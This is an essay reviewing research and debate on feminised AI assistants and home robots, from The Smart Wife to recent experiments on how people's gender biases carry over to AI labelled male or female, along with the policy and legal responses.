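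Under a green light, the grocery speaker might reorder milk without asking. Amber would mean it has to check first, for example before swapping brands. A hard limit might be that it never uses what it overhears to sell the family anything. Anyone in the kitchen, including a guest, could say a safeword to stop it listening. Aftercare could be a monthly summary of what it bought and recorded, with an offer to delete the recordings or change the rules.

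Having a device ask for permission goes further than giving it a new voice because it changes what the device may do and who can stop it. The requests could become tiresome, though, and people who are asked too often tend to say yes to everything. Getting consent from a whole household is harder still. In the 31 Australian homes, a man usually set up the technology, and a speaker that asked only him for permission would not have the consent of anyone else living there.

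The paper also covers intimate interactions with humanlike devices, where the concern is how users behave. Kennedy and Strengers write that smart wives can't consent to what people ask of them. Paxling reports that the two authors still see some advantage in sex robots designed around affirmative consent, because they conjecture that people carry habits from robots into other relationships.

A 2022 article built around excerpts from conversations with Alexa argued that urban scholars should treat conversational AI as a critical urban challenge, since more of life now happens at home. It also argued that Alexa's friendly feminine personality hides environmental and gender effects, and that the reboot offers researchers ways to intervene.

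### What the companies changed

The companies had started to change before the book came out. In 2017, Quartz and other outlets reported on the assistants' replies to insults, and in 2018 more than 150,000 people signed a petition asking for Siri and Alexa to push back. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, credit this public pressure for the more assertive replies the companies then introduced and for the line Amazon added to its guidelines about Alexa having no gender.

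Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in 2021, a few months after *The Smart Wife* was published. The controversy was already four years old by then, and the UNESCO report had been out for two years, so the book deserves little of the credit. Google had taken a different approach to the problem by 2021, when Порфирьева noted that Google Assistant users chose between voices labelled by colour, such as "orange" and "red".

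Ramona Vijeyarasa, a legal scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* (2026) that assistants "almost always default to female". That is too sweeping, given what Apple did. She is more convincing on replies to abuse, saying that many developers still fall back on stock lines such as "Hmm, I'm not sure what you meant by that question." Siri's reply in 2019 was much the same, polite but empty, where earlier replies had been flirtatious.

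The bolder replies have mostly come from campaigns. In 2022 Lux, a Unilever beauty brand, created an add-on that let Alexa and Google Assistant respond to sexist insults with insults. In March 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an add-on that makes Alexa respond with an explanation of why a remark is sexist and figures on the harm that verbal abuse does to women. People have to choose to use these add-ons, so they probably don't reach those who most need them.

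Lima and Morisseau think these replies could backfire, because people who feel that a machine is controlling them may become more resistant. Their evidence is indirect, since the study they cite in support wasn't about voice assistants. It found that 1,486 Chinese students reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of gender, which the students considered patronising. Lima and Morisseau also cite contrary evidence from an experiment in which a robot's feminist behaviour made it more credible to girls and reduced gender bias in boys. For adults at home, they would try a milder reply, such as "This could be misinterpreted."

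They agree with Kennedy on the larger point. They argue that if a company can deal with sexism by rewriting a few replies, it gets a new image without having to question the rest of the design. The changes so far fit that description. A reporter can test an assistant's voice and replies in an afternoon, but the makeup of the teams that build it is harder to see from outside. Vijeyarasa puts women at 22% of AI professionals worldwide.

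### What the law covers

Vijeyarasa says most jurisdictions have no rules on gender stereotyping in the design of AI. The European Union's AI Act bans some systems and requires risk assessments for uses it classes as high-risk, but most assistants fall outside the high-risk class, and stereotyping or making abuse seem normal isn't enough for a ban. The Act would ban an assistant that distorted people's behaviour and encouraged dangerous conduct, whatever its voice. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems but not for those of private companies. Australia, where Strengers and Kennedy work, has signalled that it will rely on its existing laws.

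Vijeyarasa wants legislation that treats gendered harm as high-risk. Companies would have to assess how a product affects women, show that they had minimised the harm and pay a penalty if they hadn't. She argues that voluntary codes can't shift norms this entrenched. Her argument directly challenges the reboot, which depends largely on designers, studios and journalists choosing to behave differently. Rottenberg identifies ethical guidelines as one of the reboot's key proposals, but a company can adopt guidelines and then ignore them. Strengers and Kennedy support some legislation, such as right-to-repair laws, but on gender they mostly rely on persuasion.

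Since 2017, bad publicity has changed Siri and Alexa without any new law, but it has changed little beyond what the publicity was about. A law could reach further, but it would need better evidence than a manifesto does. A regulator who wants to fine Amazon has to show harm, which a designer doesn't need to do before dropping a servile personality. Maines complains that the book offers little on how to measure that harm, and that complaint would come up early in a court case.

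Vijeyarasa cites studies estimating that 10 to 44% of conversations, or even half, contain verbal abuse. Lima and Morisseau reply, in effect, that nobody outside the companies knows how often customers insult their assistants, because Amazon, Apple and Google don't release the conversations. They want the companies to analyse the data together with researchers. A law requiring this, with privacy protections for users, would be a much smaller step than the one Vijeyarasa proposes, and would help show whether that larger step is justified.

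## Chatbots, home robots and new experiments: 2022 to 2026

*The Smart Wife* came out two years before ChatGPT, a generative chatbot that produces its replies with a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text. Many people now ask such chatbots for things they might once have asked Alexa for. Strengers seems to have said very little in public about these chatbots, and her current research is on home robots. Other researchers have begun to run the kind of experiment the book lacked, in which people meet the same machine presented as a man or as a woman.

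### Chatbots with no declared gender

Much of the case against the smart wife depends on a female name, voice or body. ChatGPT doesn't have a woman's name, and someone who types to it and reads the answers never hears a voice, so it is hard to accuse the company of choosing a female persona.

Users may assign a gender to an AI themselves, and Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) note in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* that people often do so without any cue in the design. People typically take ChatGPT to be male, but researchers have reversed that impression by highlighting abilities considered feminine, such as emotional support. An abstract in Trinity College Dublin's *Gender and AI symposium programme and registration* similarly reports implicit gender stereotyping with ChatGPT even without gender cues.

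If people start to think of a chatbot as female once it comforts them, they are still associating women with care, much as Strengers and Kennedy would expect. But no designer made the chatbot female, and the feminist reboot mostly asks designers to change things they have chosen. The tendency to see chatbots as male by default also fits the argument poorly, since someone who asks ChatGPT to plan the week's meals may picture a man doing it, which is nearly the opposite of a smart wife. The complaint about a servile personality applies more easily, because a chatbot can apologise in text as readily as Alexa does aloud. Strengers doesn't appear to have extended the argument in this way.

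### From the wife to the pet

Her own work has moved towards physical robots. Monash University's *Home helper robots* describes a project that the Australian Research Council is funding from 2025 to 2029 through a fellowship for Strengers. She and Jessie Liu are studying what happens when people bring "cute" helper robots into everyday life, and the relationships people form with human-like AI. Strengers says the project can identify the "opportunities and risks posed by emerging home robots and anthropomorphised AI", and she is interested in what these technologies will mean for care and intimacy.

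The early stages resemble her 2015 study of magazine articles. The team is analysing the websites, brochures and videos of robot makers, mainly in the United States, South Korea, Japan and China. It is also watching influencers' unboxing videos of new robots and visiting trade shows and museums. In 2025 the researchers saw companion robots such as Lovot, Nikobo and Qoobo at iREX, a large Japanese robot exhibition. They also visited a Lovot café in Tokyo. This work should give a good picture of what the industry is promising, but unboxing videos can't show much about living with a robot because they cover the first hour and the person filming often got the robot early.

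Monash University plans to study about 18 households for the project over two years, in three groups: early adopters, families with young children and older adults. Each household will take part for three to five months, with home visits, interviews, video activities and workshops about the future. There are no household findings yet. The design improves on the earlier study of 31 homes, where most people were enthusiasts, because it includes people who may not be, such as a grandmother with a companion robot. A few months is also long enough to see whether the novelty wears off.

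Gender does not appear in the project's four stated objectives, which cover the robots' aesthetic design and human-like AI. This is a real change of subject from a book about wives, and it follows a change in the products. Ngo (2026), in *Robot makers use cute and humanlike designs to win user trust*, describes Moflin, a fluffy, slightly hamster-like robot pet, and Dot, a delivery vehicle with a round body and big eyes. DoorDash, which makes Dot, hopes the eyes will improve "human acceptance", and its head of autonomy wants people to accept robots as they accept cats and dogs.

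Strengers explained the female persona in almost the same terms in 2020, as a way to help people like a device and let it into their homes. If a robot hamster does this just as well, a female persona is only one way to do it. Several of the book's objections would then no longer apply, because a robot hamster's mistakes are unlikely to make anyone think less of women.

The objection about care is harder to dismiss. Companies sell robots such as ElliQ and Hyodol to keep older people company and remind them to take their medicine, and other robots tell children stories. This is wifework by the book's definition, whatever the robot looks like. A brother and sister might buy their widowed father a companion robot because neither can visit on weekdays. If the sister used to ring him every evening, the robot may spare her some calls, but it may also let the siblings avoid discussing why she was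 always the one who rang.

Some of the new robots are closer to the original smart wife. The Monash team is also following humanoids, including Neo, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, reports that Neo is 168 centimetres tall and costs US$20,000, and that 1X promises it will fold laundry and load the dishwasher. If a task is too hard for Neo's AI, a 1X employee in a virtual reality headset takes over and can see whatever the robot can inside the house. Kennedy used to tell people to ask whether they trusted the corporation behind the woman, and with Neo there may also be a person operating the robot.

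### Where a feminine form helps

Strengers had tied the commercial appeal of a feminine machine to traditionally feminine work. Videira and DeAndrea (2026) tested a closely related idea in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*. Participants evaluated assistants that appeared male or female and performed either a stereotypically feminine or a stereotypically masculine task. The researchers measured credibility, defined as competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

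They found no overall preference for female assistants. Assistants that people perceived as very feminine had the highest credibility on feminine tasks and the lowest on masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of assistants that people perceived as masculine.

This supports what Strengers said, and counts against the looser idea that people simply like female assistants more. The same pattern seems to hold for robots. Grassini et al. (2026) cite studies in which people accepted a robot more readily when its apparent gender fitted the stereotype of its job, in healthcare or security for instance. The assistant study has a weakness, because its main result depends on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was. Researchers can't randomly assign that impression as they can the assistant's gender, and people who find an assistant very feminine may already differ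 from those who don't.

If the result holds, a feminine persona helps a kitchen speaker that mostly handles timers and shopping lists, but it would make a general-purpose chatbot less credible when debugging code. A masculine persona wouldn't hurt the chatbot's credibility on any task. Chatbot makers would therefore have a commercial reason to avoid a strongly feminine persona, because of the same stereotype that led to Alexa's feminine persona.

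### A bot labelled female

The largest of the new experiments with published details looked at cooperation. For Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri's *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in economics, for points worth real money. Two players choose at the same moment whether to "go team" or "go solo". If both go team, each gets 70 points, and if both go solo, each gets 30. A player who goes solo against someone who goes team gets 100.

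Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and also predicted what the partner would do. In eight of the rounds, a label described the partner as a human or a bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. But a computer picked all the partners' moves at random, so participants couldn't have learned from their partners' play that men and women behave differently.

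Participants cooperated with bots labelled female 55.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for bots with no gender, 47.5% for non-binary bots and 40.3% for bots labelled male. For partners labelled human, the figures were 62.2% for women and 39.1% for men. The female label therefore increased cooperation with bots in a game unrelated to housework. Both men and women responded to the label, though women responded more strongly.

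LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), a press release from the Munich university where Karpus works, gave as the main result that people exploited female-labelled AI and distrusted male-labelled AI. Players counted as exploiting a partner if they went solo while expecting the partner to go team, and as distrusting a partner if they went solo because they expected the partner to go solo too.

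Counting human and bot partners together, participants cooperated in about 59% of games with female partners, exploited the partner in 20% and acted alone out of distrust in 21%. With male partners, they cooperated in about 40% of games, exploited the partner in 11% and acted alone out of distrust in 49%. They exploited female partners nearly twice as often, but also cooperated with them much more.

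But participants could exploit only partners they expected to cooperate, and they expected cooperation far more often from female partners. When they expected it, they took advantage about 28% of the time with both female and male partners. The female label seems to have changed what people expected of a partner more than how willing they were to take advantage. That expectation is still a stereotype, and female partners were still exploited more often, but this isn't quite the contempt that the word "exploited" suggests.

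Participants treated bots worse than humans. Of their decisions to go solo, 40.6% were exploitative when the partner was a bot, compared with 29.5% when the partner was human. The share was highest against female bots, but only the male label differed significantly from the rest in the statistical tests. Participants treated female, non-binary and genderless partners much alike, and exploited genderless partners in about 19% of games. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will treat a genderless assistant better.

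In this experiment, people mostly treated gendered machines as they treat people. Bazazi and colleagues also suggest that giving AI a gender makes people more cooperative, since earlier experiments with genderless AI had found less cooperation. Their own data give this little support, because participants cooperated with the genderless bot about as much as they did, on average, with the male and female ones. The more important result is that the gender labels ranked in almost the same order for bots as for humans.

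### Johan and Johanna

Dellinger (2026), in *AI Agents Successfully Recreate the Gender Pay Gap*, reports that researchers at the University of Limerick in Ireland used a more lifelike setting, a virtual reality office where AI assistants helped 189 knowledge workers with tasks. The assistants used identical technology but appeared as a text chatbot, a desktop robot or a human-looking colleague named either Johan or Johanna.

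Participants then divided real money between themselves and the assistants, so being generous cost them money. Johanna received 10.25% less than Johan for the same work, according to *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026). Both received more than the chatbot or the robot. Dellinger compares the difference to the real gender pay gap, but the similar size is probably a coincidence, because the real gap comes partly from men and women working different jobs and hours.

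In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 34 participants insisted they would trust and reward an assistant the same whatever its gender. Three accepted that bias might have affected their behaviour, and one admitted to trusting women less. Some of the 30 may be right about themselves, since a minority of stingy participants could produce an average gap of 10%. Still, a researcher who had only asked people about their behaviour would have found almost no bias. That is a problem for anyone who studies this subject through interviews, as Strengers largely has.

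When the researchers asked people which kind of assistant they would prefer, they most often chose a female-presenting one, but they paid the female assistant less. This resembles what Strengers and Kennedy say about housework, which families depend on and society undervalues, and it fits their argument better than any other result here.

The Limerick results differ from those of the cooperation game. Participants in the game distrusted male bots, but Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reports that people in the virtual office tended to trust the male assistant more. The two studies may involve different kinds of trust. In the game, trust means expecting a partner not to cheat, while in an office it mostly means expecting good work. Many people believe that women are nicer and men are more capable, which would be consistent with both results.

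In a second mismatch, the Limerick participants thought Johan seemed more human than Johanna, whereas Bazazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found female bots more human than male ones. Perhaps the particular characters explain this. With only one Johan and one Johanna, a difference between two avatars could be mistaken for a difference between men and women. A repeat with a dozen male and a dozen female avatars would be more convincing.

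*Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) reports another experiment relevant to the way Strengers's hosts blamed the female voice for glitches. Participants judged managers after decisions about an award. Male managers gained more from a good outcome, and participants were disproportionately hard on female managers, especially female AI managers, after a bad one. A manager withholding an award is very different from a speaker mishearing "milk", but the result makes it more plausible that Alexa's voice affected how much blame it got.

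### Whether any of this reaches women

In all these experiments, participants applied their existing biases about men and women to software. Strengers and Kennedy's most serious claim is about the reverse effect, that living with feminised machines changes how people treat women. None of the experiments measured that. Bazazi and colleagues worry that discriminating against gendered AI "could foster harmful habits", but they didn't test it.

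Others have tested parts of the idea. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, published in iScience, reports that how people's interactions with a bot go can affect how they then treat other people. This partly answers Maines, who questioned whether people who swear at robots would go on to abuse human workers. However, the bot was a simple program with a picture of a robot, and the researchers say a bot that could talk might have a different effect. To test the claim about women, they would need to give the bot a gender and check whether the spillover affects women more than men.

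Another possible route is through people's beliefs. In *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype*, Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) found that human-like chatbots made a sexist stereotype more credible to conservative women. But a human-like chatbot isn't necessarily a feminine one, and a person can find a stereotype more credible without treating anyone differently.

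An experiment on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for randomised trials, includes a measure of gender bias. Participants play 20 rounds of a game with advice from an assistant. They then take a brief implicit association test, which uses how quickly people pair words or pictures as a sign of bias, and say what gender they thought the assistant had. If scores differed between groups with different assistants, it would suggest the assistant had affected people's associations. That would be a start, but the test doesn't measure behaviour, such as whether people leave the washing-up to women.

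The laboratory also differs from a home in ways that could matter a lot. Participants in the cooperation game saw eight labels in quick succession, which draws attention to gender, and read in the instructions that each bot had chosen its gender after training. Home speakers come with no such explanation. Johanna had a body and sat next to people, while most voice assistants have no body. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) reports that a visible human-like form changes how people judge an AI manager of a given gender. Results for labels may therefore not hold for avatars, and results for either may not hold for home voice assistants.

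People also give Alexa orders rather than bargaining with it or paying it. They give it thousands over several years, and much of the time they probably don't think of it as a person. Familiarity might wear away whatever effect a female voice has in the first week, or repetition might build a habit that a short experiment would miss. To find out, researchers could give a few hundred households the same speaker, randomly assign each a male or female voice, and record over a year or so how household members talk to each other and who does the chores. Strengers's 18 households will live with their robots for months, longer than any participant spent with Johanna, but the plan doesn't include a comparison between feminine robots and others.
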